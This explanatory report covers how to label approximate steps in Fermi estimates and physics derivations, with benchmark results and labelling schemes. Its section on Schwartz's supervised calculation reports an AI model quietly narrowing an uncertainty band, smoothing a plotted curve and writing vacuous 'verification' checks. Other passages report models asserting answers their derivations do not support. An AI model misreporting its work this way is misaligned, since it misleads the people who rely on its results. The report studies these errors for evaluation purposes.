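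We can check this by supposing that each guess is either twice or half the true value, with equal chances.

| Guesses erring each way | Estimate is off by a factor of | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1 (exactly right) | 31% |
| 4 and 2 | 4 | 47% |
| 5 and 1 | 16 | 19% |
| 6 and 0 | 64 | 3% |

The estimate is within a factor of four 78% of the time, even though every guess in it is off by a factor of two. A labeller who marked each guess as wrong would reject a method that usually works.

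The calculation assumes that the factors are about equally uncertain, but in the fish estimate they aren't. Geographers know the area of the oceans to within a few per cent, while the guess for the space around each fish could easily be off by a factor of a hundred. Almost all the uncertainty comes from that guess, so a labeller with limited time should check it first.

### Two wrong guesses and a right answer

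*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presents REALFP, a dataset of 928 Fermi problems collected from quizzes, competitions and websites. One problem asks how many litres of water a school uses each week. The reference solution is 516 students times 18 litres a day times 7 days, which is 65,016 litres.

Suppose a solver guesses that 5,000 students use 2 litres a day each, which gives 70,000 litres over seven days. That total is within 8% of the reference, although each guess is off by a factor of about ten, because the errors go in opposite directions. I would say both guesses were wrong steps, if the reference figures are right, because either one alone would have thrown the answer off by a factor of about ten. The wrong student count would also cause problems if someone used it to order desks.

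In this case, the step labels depend on the order of the two bad guesses. Suppose the solver writes down the number of students first. Most continuations from there would use a sensible figure for water and come out about ten times too high, so a rollout label marks the line as bad. Once the solver has also written "2 litres", only the multiplication is left, and nearly every continuation reaches the accepted answer, so the second bad guess is labelled good. If the solver had made the same guesses in the opposite order, the labels would have swapped. The earliest-error rule also marks whichever guess comes first as the error.

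A labeller can avoid this by giving each guess its own tolerance. Abrams recommends something similar for the competition, where the three steps of the fish problem appear as separate questions with separate marks. The school solver would then lose marks for both guesses and get full marks for the total.

But separate marks depend on a good answer key. Students in the event write only the power of ten, and the key for the fish problem is 8, 15 and 12. A student who used the more realistic depth of 200 metres, and cubed the 20 metres correctly, would answer 17 for the volume, earning one point out of five, and 13 for the number of fish, earning three out of five.

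### How much error the scoring allows

The event rules in Science Olympiad's *Fermi Questions* (2024) award five points for the correct power of ten, three for an answer one power away, and one for an answer two away. The North Carolina branch's rules (NC Science Olympiad, 2020) award seven, five, three and one, so an answer three powers of ten away still earns a point. The organizers chose how much error to forgive, and nothing about the questions determines either scale.

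Such a wide tolerance makes some plainly false steps acceptable. To find the number of seconds in a year, Abrams suggests using 4,000 seconds in an hour, 25 hours in a day and 400 days in a year. All three figures are too high, so their errors don't cancel, and the product of 4 × 10⁷ is 27% above the true value, but the power of ten is still correct. Rounding causes trouble only near the boundary, which the rules put at 5, so 4.99 × 10⁶ counts as an exponent of 6 and 5 × 10⁶ as an exponent of 7.

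Researchers who test language models on REALFP use a smoother score,

score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ |log₁₀(A′/A)|),

where A′ is the model's answer and A the reference. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, present it as the competition's rule, with full credit for any answer in the same order of magnitude and a third off for each order of magnitude beyond that. The formula is stricter. An answer of twice the reference scores 0.90, five times the reference scores 0.77, and only an exact match scores 1.

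Liu and colleagues gave 556 REALFP questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, using prompts with three levels of detail. Average scores ranged from 0.398 to 0.500. They also had GPT-3.5 sort the questions into "standard" ones, which were clear and concise, and "specific" ones, which were vague or relied on obscure facts. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.500 on the standard questions and 0.353 on the specific ones. The other two models also did better on standard questions, but their reported scores can't all be right, because their scores on specific questions almost equal their overall scores. That is impossible if they did clearly better on the standard questions, which made up 45% of the set.

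Newer models do better. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a public results page, gives an average score of 0.606 for an unnamed frontier model in May 2026. Half of the model's answers were within a factor of about six of the reference. Some of the remaining error comes from the references. Sentinel found cases where the model was right and the key was wrong, including a physics question whose key used the wrong formula. It therefore asks reviewers to decide whether each low score comes from the model, the key, an ambiguous question, or a slip in calculation or format. Kalyan and colleagues described their own solutions as only "one potential way" to approach each problem. That caution is warranted for the school problem, whose key counts seven days of water use a week although most schools open for five.

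### Errors that don't cancel

The square-root rule fails when the errors have a common cause. If a solver guesses the distance between fish too high by a factor of 2 and then cubes it, the volume is too high by 8. Three independent errors of the same size would typically give only 2^√3, or 3.3. More generally, if every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

σ√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

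For six factors, each off by 2, a correlation of 0.5 raises the typical error from 5.5 to 24.

Repeated answers to the same question can also share an error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much of the error is shared. They asked 15 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 529 REALFP questions and collected 2.51 million answers. They split each answer's error, measured in powers of ten, into the model's average error on that question and the scatter around that average. Combining answers removes the scatter but not an error that all the answers share.

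Repeated answers from the same model shared nearly all their error. For the median model, the average error on each question accounted for 90.6% of the variance. Combining thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, compared with 74–79% if the answers had been scattered evenly around the truth. With a correlation of 0.906, thirty answers carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

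Fortuna and Bertalanič also let models read one another's answers and revise their own. In groups of five, the spread of answers shrank by 93%, but the shared error stayed the same. Using different models helped a little, though no mixture beat a group of copies of the most accurate model. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Even with this trend removed, the errors of different models had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69.

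Some of the agreement may reflect errors in the answer key. On 29 questions, the models agreed with one another but differed from the key by a factor of 30 or more. Fortuna and Bertalanič could check four of these independently, and the models were right on all four. But removing all 29 questions changed the models' average error only slightly.

These results may not carry over to stronger models. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no frontier models, turned off extended reasoning, and asked for the final number before the explanation, so the answers were probably closer to quick guesses than to products of written factors. When they instead had models list factors for a calculator to multiply, the average error grew by about half a power of ten. They conclude that the main problem was the models' poor choice of factors, not their arithmetic. Such mistakes are harder for labellers to catch, because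 arithmetic is the easiest thing to check.

Shared error is also a problem for rollout labels. Suppose a model always underestimates how much water a student uses by a factor of ten. After a good guess at the number of students, all eight continuations would miss the accepted answer, so the good guess would score zero. Sampling eighty continuations would give the same result.

Repeated sampling helps when a model's answers are erratic. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked models 15 questions, such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. Single answers from Llama 2 70B were off by an average of 29 times the true value, while the median of thirty answers was off by about half the true value. Taking the median barely changed the error for GPT-4, whose answers were steadier.

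A solver could make a labeller's job easier by giving a range with each guess, if the ranges were reliable. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports that when small commercial models gave ranges they were supposedly 99% sure of, only about 65% contained the answer. Asking for more certainty hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% certainty and 64% of the time when it was asked for 99%. Model estimates still carry some information. *OpenEstimate* (2025) reports that estimates from six frontier models were worth about five samples from the real data.

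### Rules of thumb in chemistry and biology

A rule of thumb is a guess that a whole field has adopted. Chemists often say that a reaction goes twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming. The Arrhenius equation shows when this holds. It gives the rate constant as

k = A e^(−E/RT),

where T is the absolute temperature, R the gas constant, A a constant for the reaction, and E the activation energy, roughly the energy that molecules need in order to react. The table shows what the equation predicts for 10 °C of warming.

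| Activation energy | Warming | Rate multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 53 kJ/mol | 25 to 35 °C | 2.0 |
| 20 kJ/mol | 25 to 35 °C | 1.3 |
| 100 kJ/mol | 25 to 35 °C | 3.7 |
| 53 kJ/mol | 225 to 235 °C | 1.3 |

The rule works near room temperature for reactions with an activation energy of around 50 kJ/mol, which many common reactions have. Exceptions include reactions that depend on an enzyme, which slow down once heat destroys the enzyme, and the reaction of nitric oxide with oxygen, which slows down as the gases get warmer.

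Biologists long repeated that bacteria in the human body outnumber human cells by ten to one. Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016), in *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells*, traced the bacterial count in this ratio to a one-sentence estimate from the 1970s, which multiplied 10¹¹ bacteria per gram by one litre of gut contents to get 10¹⁴. But bacteria are that dense only in the colon, which holds about 0.4 litres. The stomach and most of the small intestine have at most about 10⁴ bacteria per millilitre. The corrected total is 3.8 × 10¹³ bacteria.

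The figure of 10¹⁴ bacteria in the human body was quite good for a Fermi estimate, since it was less than three times too high. The ratio of ten bacteria to one human cell was nearly eight times too high. It implies 10¹³ human cells, but Sender and colleagues estimate 3.0 × 10¹³, so dividing a bacterial count that was too high by a human cell count that was too low compounded the errors. The revised ratio is 1.3 to one, although it is about ten to one if one counts only human cells with a nucleus, which excludes red blood cells.

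### Three ways for a rule to fail

The rule itself may be wrong. Neuroscientists used to accept that the brain has ten glial cells (the cells that support neurons) for every neuron, but a later analysis found a ratio of about one to one. A labeller who doesn't know the right answer can still check what measurement a rule is based on. Sender and colleagues found that every paper citing a source for the number of gut bacteria led back to the same rough estimate. That was a good reason to doubt the number even before anyone had a better one.

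How much a bad rule matters depends on the calculation. An earlier count of the body's cells used the ten-to-one rule and got 3 trillion glial cells, compared with 85 billion in the revised count. But glial cells made up only 8% of the old total, so the error hardly affected it. If the glial estimate had been multiplied by the other quantities instead of added to them, the answer would have been wrong by the same factor as the estimate.

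A solver can also go wrong by using a good rule outside its range. Suppose someone assumes that a reaction rate doubles between 225 and 235 °C. A chemist can spot the mistake without calculating the answer, because the problem gives the temperature and the limits of the rule follow from the Arrhenius equation. Sender and colleagues' ratio of 1.3 bacteria to each human cell is for a 70-kilogram man. For a typical woman they give 2.2, mainly because women have less blood and so fewer red blood cells. A labeller who knows this can mark the use of 1.3 for a woman as wrong.

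Finally, a good rule can give a wrong answer in an unusual case. The number of bacteria varies from man to man by about 52%, so some men of that weight carry twice the average. A solver who uses the average for one of them gets half the true number, although nothing in the problem suggested a different figure. The same thing happens when a physician applies a sound rule to a patient who is a rare exception. A labeller can't detect this without knowing the answer, and the step was reasonable given what the solver knew.

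Even a labeller who knows the right answer can't tell from one failure whether a rule is bad or was just unlucky. They would need to see it used many times. If a rule is supposed to work 90% of the time, a single failure is unremarkable, but five or more failures in ten independent uses would happen by chance in only about one of every 600 sets of ten.

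## Which mistakes do AI systems make in approximate derivations?

Physicists have begun to publish accounts of AI systems doing long approximate calculations, including what went wrong. In *Vibe physics*, published on Anthropic's website in March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation in December 2025. Schwartz gave Claude only text prompts and never edited a file. He picked a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself. Within three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft that looked professional.

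### The calculation

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. The C-parameter describes the shape of the debris and runs from 0 for two back-to-back jets to 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. Three particles can reach at most C = 3/4, when they have equal energies and fly apart at 120° to each other, so higher values need at least a fourth particle. The usual approximation contains logarithms of C − 3/4 that grow without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above. Claude's task was to add up the largest of these logarithms to all orders, which physicists call resummation.

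The method relies on a factorization formula, which divides the calculation into a hard function for the production of the three particles, a jet function for each of them as it splits into nearly parallel particles, and a soft function for low-energy radiation.

The finished paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), has many inexact steps that a labeller should accept. For example, it keeps only the leading effect of the extra radiation. It also has to switch from the resummed formula to the ordinary one somewhere, and does so roughly midway between two plausible points. The stated uncertainty includes the effect of moving the switch in both directions.

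### A formula from another system

The most serious mistake was in the factorization formula, on which all the later results depended. Schwartz found that Claude had copied something over from a different physical system without modifying it. He doesn't name the system, but the finished paper explains why the C-parameter needs its own jet function. For two older measures of an event's shape, thrust and heavy jet mass, the jet function depends only on the jet's mass m. For the C-parameter, the direction of the split matters too. To leading order, a jet that splits in two raises C by

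(9/2)(m²/Q²) sin²φ,

where Q is the total energy and φ the angle between the plane of the split and the plane of the three jets. A split within the plane of the jets has no effect, however heavy the jet.

Of the four complaints a labeller can make about a step (it is false, its assumption is unstated, its assumption is unjustified here, or its error is too large), the unjustified assumption fits this formula best. A copied formula can be correct in its original setting, so someone reading only that line would see little wrong with it. Schwartz says it looked natural and that even he didn't spot the problem right away, and confirming it took him hours. When he told Claude to derive a new jet function from first principles, Claude did so and corrected the formula. Under the earliest-error rule, a labeller would have marked this formula wrong and left nearly all the rest of the draft unlabelled,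 including the mistakes below.

### A missing angle

The draft also asserted, without deriving it, that a low-energy gluon (a particle that carries the strong force) raises C in proportion to its energy ω, so that the increase is roughly ω/Q. To test this, start from the formula for C as a sum over pairs of particles,

C = (3/Q²) Σ EᵢEⱼ sin²θᵢⱼ,

where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the energies of the pair and θᵢⱼ is the angle between them. The three jets alone give 3/4. The gluon takes its energy from them, which lowers their contribution by (3/2)(ω/Q). Pairing the gluon with each jet adds (3/2)(ω/Q)(1 + sin²ψ), where ψ is the gluon's angle from the plane of the jets. Most of this cancels, leaving

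C − 3/4 = (3/2)(ω/Q) sin²ψ.

Schwartz calls the correct effect quadratic because it depends on the square of ω sin ψ, the gluon's momentum out of the plane. A gluon at right angles to the plane raises C by 1.5ω/Q and one at 10° to the plane raises it by 0.045ω/Q, while a gluon in the plane leaves C unchanged.

ω/Q is defensible as a rough estimate, and the finished paper uses the same scaling to set the typical energy of the soft particles. But the soft function sums over gluons in every direction, so leaving out the angle there makes the result wrong. As before, the step is unjustified where Claude used it, and it is also false as an exact statement about every gluon.

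This time, a labeller who knew the definition of C could have caught the mistake from the line alone. The definition is C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁), where the λs add up to 1 and describe how the momentum is spread along three perpendicular directions. If every particle lies in one plane, one λ is zero and the other two add up to 1, so their product is at most 1/4 and C is at most 3/4. A gluon in the plane therefore can't push C above 3/4, whatever its energy.

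### An uncertainty band that was too good

A truncated calculation like this one depends on arbitrary energy scales that would not affect an exact answer. Physicists vary these scales, usually by a factor of two each way, to estimate the size of the missing terms. Schwartz asked Claude for an uncertainty band that included variations of the hard, jet and soft scales, but Claude judged the hard variations too large and left them out.

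Claude left the hard scale's contribution out of the uncertainty band because it was large, whereas scientists often drop a term because it is small. This narrowed the band without making the calculation more accurate. Claude didn't disclose the omission, but a note under the plot would not have fixed it, because nothing justified leaving out a known source of uncertainty. The finished paper includes the hard scale, and its uncertainty is about ±15–20% for C between 0.75 and 0.85.

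Claude then adjusted the curve because it didn't look smooth enough. The main complaint here is falsity, since the plot presented altered values as calculated results. The curve in the finished paper still has a small jump at C = 3/4, where the true distribution should be continuous. The paper notes that the jump is well within the uncertainty band. This imperfection is acceptable because readers know about it and can compare its size with the stated error.

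A labeller could not have found either change from the plot alone and would have needed the code that drew it. Schwartz at first thought the plot looked great, and he says the corrected version looks similar.

### Which checks found the errors

Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to do, but Claude then did each one in about five minutes, and each revealed bugs. One standard check is that the prediction doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale at which the factors are combined. In the finished paper this requires

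γ_H = γ_J + γ_S,

where the three numbers describe how the hard, jet and soft functions change with that scale. The values are γ_H = −a − 12.45, γ_J = −a − 24.90 and γ_S = 12.45, where a is the same number in both places, so the two sides agree. With the jet functions used for thrust, γ_J would be just −a, and the two sides would differ by about 25.

Comparing the result with earlier work can be a weaker test than the scale check. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber had calculated the coefficients of the logarithms in 1997, and one of these coefficients depends on γ_J + 2γ_S. The −24.90 and twice 12.45 cancel in this sum, so a calculation that left out both numbers would reproduce the 1997 coefficient but fail the scale check.

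Some of Claude's checks could not have found an error. In one, it replaced the resummed formula with the unresummed one multiplied by a correction factor, then confirmed that this product equaled the unresummed formula when the factor was 1. In others, it produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. Schwartz also had OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini check Claude's calculations. Their checks caught many errors, but in a few cases all three models missed the same terms.

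The version dated 7 January 2026 still contains one faulty step. In deriving the effect of a splitting jet, the paper defines φ so that sin φ multiplies the part of the split in the plane of the jets, and it attributes the increase in C to that part. A few lines later it states, correctly, that splits in the plane have no effect. The final formula is right but doesn't follow from the derivation. A labeller could notice the contradiction by comparing the two passages, but not by checking the formula against a key.

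### When a familiar result takes over

Schwartz's account concerns one calculation and a model that is now a year old. Liu, Li and colleagues tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory (*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, 2026). Twelve models scored above 95%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered all 75 correctly. Liu and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 sort each wrong answer into one of four categories by its decisive cause.

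| Cause of the wrong answer | Stronger half of models | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics or method | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Slip in carrying out the calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Familiar result overrides the problem or the derivation | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Not the answer requested, or not in the requested form | 31.5% | 20.8% |

These are shares of each group's errors. Familiar results account for a larger share of the stronger models' errors, but those models make far fewer errors overall. Combining the shares with the accuracy scores suggests that familiar results caused errors in about 4% of all answers from the weaker models and 1% from the stronger ones. Errors from wrong physics fell much more steeply, from about 15% of answers to 1%.

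In one example, the problem specified a definition of a conserved charge. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, derived the correct expression and then multiplied it by a constant to match the usual textbook definition. The rescaling is standard, so a labeller who saw only that last step might well accept it. A labeller who also had the problem statement could easily see that the final answer used the wrong definition.

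The last row of the table includes unrequested approximations. A solver who gave T₀ when asked for a pendulum's exact period would be making this mistake, because the question allowed no error. Liu and colleagues give no separate figure for it. The row also includes answers to a different question and correct answers without the required box around them, so we can infer almost nothing from the 31.5% about how often models approximate when they shouldn't.

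In another example, the approximation was acceptable but a later exact step was wrong. The task was to find a theory that holds at energies far below the mass of the Higgs particle, which allowed the solver to leave the Higgs out. GPT-5.6 Terra did this, but its value for the square of the Higgs mass was wrong by a factor of two because it did not account for how the field was normalized. A labeller who was suspicious of approximations would have checked the step that left out the Higgs and not the mass calculation.

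Liu and colleagues also looked for correct answers whose derivations did not support them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a number called the central charge for a theory with a parameter λ. Its calculation simplifies to 2 for every λ. The next line, introduced with "After careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)", gives the correct answer, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which equals −26 rather than 2 when λ is 2. School algebra is enough to show that this step is unjustified, but a grader who checked only the answer would pass it.

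Across the 39 models, an average of 7.2% of correct answers had this kind of fault. The rate was roughly 20–40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. These figures are approximate because the judge model agreed with human experts on only 73% of such cases, compared with 98% when judging whether the final answer was correct.

### Counting unjustified assumptions

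*PRL-BENCH* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes unjustified assumptions in one of its error categories. It tested six models on research tasks based on 100 recent papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 44.27 out of 100. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 37.

A judge model, GPT-5, assigned each failed part of a task to one of four categories. One category, "derivation error", covered invalid reasoning steps, such as a spurious formula or an unjustified assumption. These made up only about 8–13% of most models' errors, though they reached 17% for GPT-5.4 in high-energy physics. Choosing an inappropriate model or formula accounted for about half of most models' errors, and calculation mistakes for 20–30%.

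The share of derivation errors probably understates how often models assume things they shouldn't. The judge had to put each failure in one category, and using a formula outside the conditions where it holds would usually count as a wrong choice of formula. Claude Opus 4.6 is a clearer case. The judge classed 64% of its errors as incomplete answers, but Miao and colleagues report that in many of these the model had kept adding unsupported assumptions to make its work look consistent.

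The breakdown also can't separate bad approximations from good ones that differ from the paper's, because the judge had to treat the reference answer and marking scheme as the only standard. One sample task uses an approximate numerical method, yet its reference answer is 0.2421075221119777, and the judge's instructions give no tolerance for numerical differences.

### Forty-nine out of fifty

By October 2026, the best models made few mistakes on research calculations with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

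| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Several of GPT-6 Astra's apparent errors came from subtle mistakes in the solutions written by the experts who set the problems. Chandra and colleagues found these mistakes when they consulted the experts, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Grading against the original solutions would have meant marking correct work wrong. Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem that no model solved, which asked for a differential equation to match a curve in a figure.

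Other models still carried formulas from one setting to another, as Claude Opus 4.5 had done for Schwartz. One problem changed a published calculation from five dimensions to four, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas, which don't hold in four. On a problem about particles in a swirling fluid, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the question, but only when it could search the web.

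Chandra and colleagues ran each model once and graded only final answers, so the scores don't show whether every step was sound. Their problems also leave little doubt about which approximation to make. In one, about microbes that feed on each other's waste, the approximation is given, and in another, the task is to find the leading term for a long random walk. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can carry out such calculations accurately, but weaker evidence that it can decide what to neglect.

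Models do much worse at open-ended research, which requires that decision. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models 56 projects based on physicists' own research. The models had to choose a method, produce numerical results and write a paper. Each model attempted every project three times, and none passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts. *FrontierPhysics* also examined GPT-6 Astra's attempts by hand and concluded that the main weaknesses of such systems were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, not gaps in physics knowledge or mistakes in execution. An attempt could also fail because of the written paper, so the pass rate doesn't measure how often a model chose a bad approximation.

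## What rules have been used to label scientific steps?

Labelling rules seldom mention approximation. Most list kinds of error, such as a miscalculation or an unwarranted assumption, and leave the labeller to decide whether replacing sin θ with θ counts as one. Some newer schemes give half marks, run the solver's code, or compare the solver's formulas with a reference solution instead of listing errors.

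### Lists of errors

In PRM800K, the set of step labels that Lightman and colleagues published in 2023, an annotator who was unsure about an approximation could mark it neutral instead of positive or negative. A neutral label recorded only the annotator's doubt, so later users of the data could not tell a clumsy step from an unjustified one.

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues described four kinds of error for annotators to look for, and did not include a middle option between correct and incorrect. Mathematical errors are wrong calculations or formulas. Logical errors include invalid deductions and "unwarranted assumptions". Conceptual errors are misunderstood or misapplied concepts, and completeness errors are missing conditions or justifications without which the solution isn't valid.

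The small-angle step at 60° fits all four categories: it is a false equation, makes an unwarranted assumption, misapplies a formula, and omits a condition. Zheng and colleagues considered sorting errors into kinds intractable, so they didn't ask annotators to record the kind of error. They encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise and gave them the reference solution to each problem. For approximations, the reference solution probably matters more than the four categories, since an annotator who sees T₀ there is unlikely to object to it in the solution being labeled.

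*LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and logical reasoning, and its annotators did record the kind of error. A knowledge-based error introduces false outside knowledge, a factual error contradicts the problem, a computational error is a miscalculation, and a logical error is a conclusion that doesn't follow from the available information. Anything else is labeled "others". In physics, 44% of the errors were logical. The largest group in chemistry was computational (47%), and in biology it was knowledge-based (44%).

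We can't tell from these shares how often a model approximated badly. Suppose a solver writes "since θ is small, sin θ = θ" for a release from 60°. The step is a factual error because calling θ small contradicts the problem, a knowledge-based error because the equation is false at that angle, and a logical error because the conclusion doesn't follow. The annotators also recorded the specific cause of each error, and those notes would be more useful here than the categories.

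### Half marks

*PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale instead of a list to label steps. Its benchmark has 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems. Three language models each split a solution into steps and grade every step 1, 0.5 or 0. A step gets 1 if it is physically and mathematically correct, 0.5 if it has "the right idea but contains a local slip, missing condition, or incomplete execution", and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant. The solution's score is the mean over the three models.

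The half mark for a missing condition is the closest any of these datasets comes to a rule about approximation. A solver who replaces sin θ with θ at 10° without mentioning that θ is small has the right idea but omits a condition, so the step gets 0.5. The instructions ask solvers to state any approximations they use. A sign error can also earn 0.5, so the grade alone doesn't show which kind of mistake the solver made. Xu and colleagues treat the first step graded below 1 as the first error in a solution, so an unstated condition counts as an error just as a wrong law does.

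Graders can also disagree about whether a condition is missing. In one problem, two identical balls at temperatures T and 2T touch and settle at 3T/2. The solver calculated each ball's change in entropy as mc ln(final temperature/initial temperature), where m is the mass and c the specific heat, and correctly got a total of mc ln(9/8). The judge model GPT-5.2 and a human expert both accepted the physics but disagreed about how much the solver had to write down. GPT-5.2 gave the step 0.5 because the solver hadn't explained the reversible path behind the formula. The expert gave it 1 because the formula already follows from such a path and needs only the initial and final states.

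PhysElite has no earliest-error rule, so the judges also grade the steps after a mistake. Xu and colleagues print two cases in which GPT-5.2 scored such steps differently. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 misread the peak spacing in a spectrum, then put the wrong spacing into the correct formula for film thickness. GPT-5.2 gave the second step 0.5. In the other, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote 27/4 instead of 21/4 in an expression for the heat absorbed by a gas, then integrated the wrong expression without further mistakes. GPT-5.2 gave the integration 0. Grading approximations requires a consistent rule for later steps, because nearly every step after an approximation inherits its error.

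### Tool calls and loose bounds

Many scientific solutions now include tool calls, such as a literature search or a short program. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) judges such a step by whether the solver chose a suitable tool, called it correctly, and interpreted and used the result properly. Proper use includes preserving the uncertainty in the tool's output, which the other rules do not require.

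*Sci-PRM* gives each step in its dataset a single label, 1 or 0, though three separate labels would have been useful. A program first runs the step's tool call and labels the step 0 if the call fails, finds nothing or takes more than 300 seconds. The remaining steps get a rollout label, which is 1 if a large enough share of the continuations reach the accepted answer. During the rollouts, a judge model also evaluates the step on the three questions, but *Sci-PRM* merges its verdicts into the same 1 or 0. A step that runs a sensible numerical check on an approximation could therefore be labeled 0 because the check took six minutes.

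*ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that does research in applied mathematics. Before a person reads a derivation, the system checks it for faults such as implicit assumptions, algebraic inconsistencies and loose bounds. A loose bound is an unusual fault because it is true. For example, if a quantity is at most n, it is also at most n log n, but for n = 1,000,000 the second bound is about 14 times weaker.

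He and colleagues give an example of the advice such a system should have: if a step loses a logarithmic factor, "check whether it matters for the final rate". A lost logarithm is harmless if the aim is only to show that an algorithm converges. But it would undermine the main claim of one of the system's own papers, that a new algorithm reaches the best speed theoretically possible for its class of problems. Whether a step is acceptable can therefore depend on the purpose of the derivation, even when every line is true.

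### Matching formulas against a graph

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-PHYSICS*, scored solutions without a judge model. They started with a book of physics questions from American PhD qualifying exams. A language model picked out the important formulas in each worked solution and listed the earlier formulas each one depends on. This produced a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from premises to conclusions and never form a loop.

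A program grades a solution by searching it for each formula in the graph. When it finds a match, it credits that formula and every formula it depends on, directly or indirectly. The score is the fraction of formulas in the graph that receive credit.

Suppose a problem asks for a pendulum's top speed and its period, and the reference finds the speed first:

1. ½mv² = mgL(1 − cos θ₀)
2. v = √(2gL(1 − cos θ₀)), from 1
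3. F = mg sin θ
4. F = mgθ, from 3
5. T = 2π√(L/g), from 4

A solver who writes only the last formula gets credit for formulas 3, 4 and 5, a score of 60%. Crediting only the formulas the solver wrote would give 20%, which is harsh on people who skip lines. Crediting every earlier formula in the reference as well would give 100%, although the solver never found the speed.

The program has to recognize the same formula in different forms. It first substitutes constants and any values given in the problem. Then it picks one of the remaining variables at random, gives the others random values between 2 and 20, solves both equations for the chosen variable, and compares the solutions. It repeats this up to 40 times. It accepts the formulas as equivalent if at least ten trials produce solutions and the two solutions agree to within about one part in a million in all of those trials.

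The equations F = mg sin θ and F = mgθ fail this test. If the program solves for F with g = 9.81, m = 3 and θ = 2, the first equation gives 26.8 and the second gives 58.9. The program treats θ as a number of radians, so the smallest angle it can use is about 115°, which is too large for the small-angle approximation. If it solves for θ instead, the sine equation has either no real solution or more than one, while F = mgθ always has exactly one. Testing smaller angles would not help much, because sin θ and θ agree to one part in a million only below about 0.14°.

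Zhao and colleagues don't claim to handle such cases, stating that "partial or approximate justifications are outside the scope" of their formulation. They also list a known cause of failure, formulas that are equivalent only in the context of the problem, and leave a context-aware test to future work. The existing test's one allowance for context is to use only positive numbers, because most physical quantities in the problems are positive and some correct rearrangements fail for negative ones.

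Approximations still get into the graph through the worked solutions. If the textbook replaces sin θ with θ, then F = mgθ becomes an official formula, and a solver who uses it gets credit. A solver who keeps the sine and calculates the true period at 30° gets no credit for the answer, because 2.041 seconds doesn't match the textbook's 2.006.

Credit for ancestors can also hide a bad step. Zhao and colleagues print a complete graph of 24 formulas for a problem about an electric field A e^(−br)/r that points away from the origin. The solver must find the charge density and the total charge. The density is proportional to the field's divergence, which measures how much the field spreads out from each point. The tenth formula correctly gives the divergence as

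A e^(−br)/r² − Ab e^(−br)/r.

The twelfth formula gives it as

−Ab e^(−br)/r² + 4πAδ(r),

which would be right for a field of A e^(−br)/r², but not for the one in the problem. The total charge is zero for either field. Since that answer depends on all the other formulas, a solver who writes only "Q = 0" gets 24 out of 24, including credit for two formulas that contradict each other.

When Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 70 solutions, it still agreed more closely with expert scores than two alternatives did. Its rank correlation with the expert scores was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.29 for a judge model that marked each solution right or wrong, and 0.21 for a method that marked steps independently.

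In a separate analysis of why solutions fail, a language model assigns each solution's first wrong step to one of seven categories. One of the most common is "condition or assumption error", meaning an invalid or unjustified condition. In the printed example, a solver must find the maximum n for which a circular orbit is stable under a force proportional to 1/rⁿ. The solver correctly derives n < 3 and then answers 3. The model labels this an unjustified assumption, but the error is partly due to the question, since n < 3 has no maximum unless n must be a whole number. Like the categories in LSR-Ben, this one is too broad to be used to count bad approximations.

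### One pendulum under six sets of rules

Consider a short solution to the problem of finding the period of a one-metre pendulum to two significant figures.

1. The force pulling the bob back along its arc is F = mg sin θ.
2. Replacing sin θ with θ gives F = mgθ.
3. This is simple harmonic motion, so T = 2π√(L/g).
4. T = 2.0 seconds.

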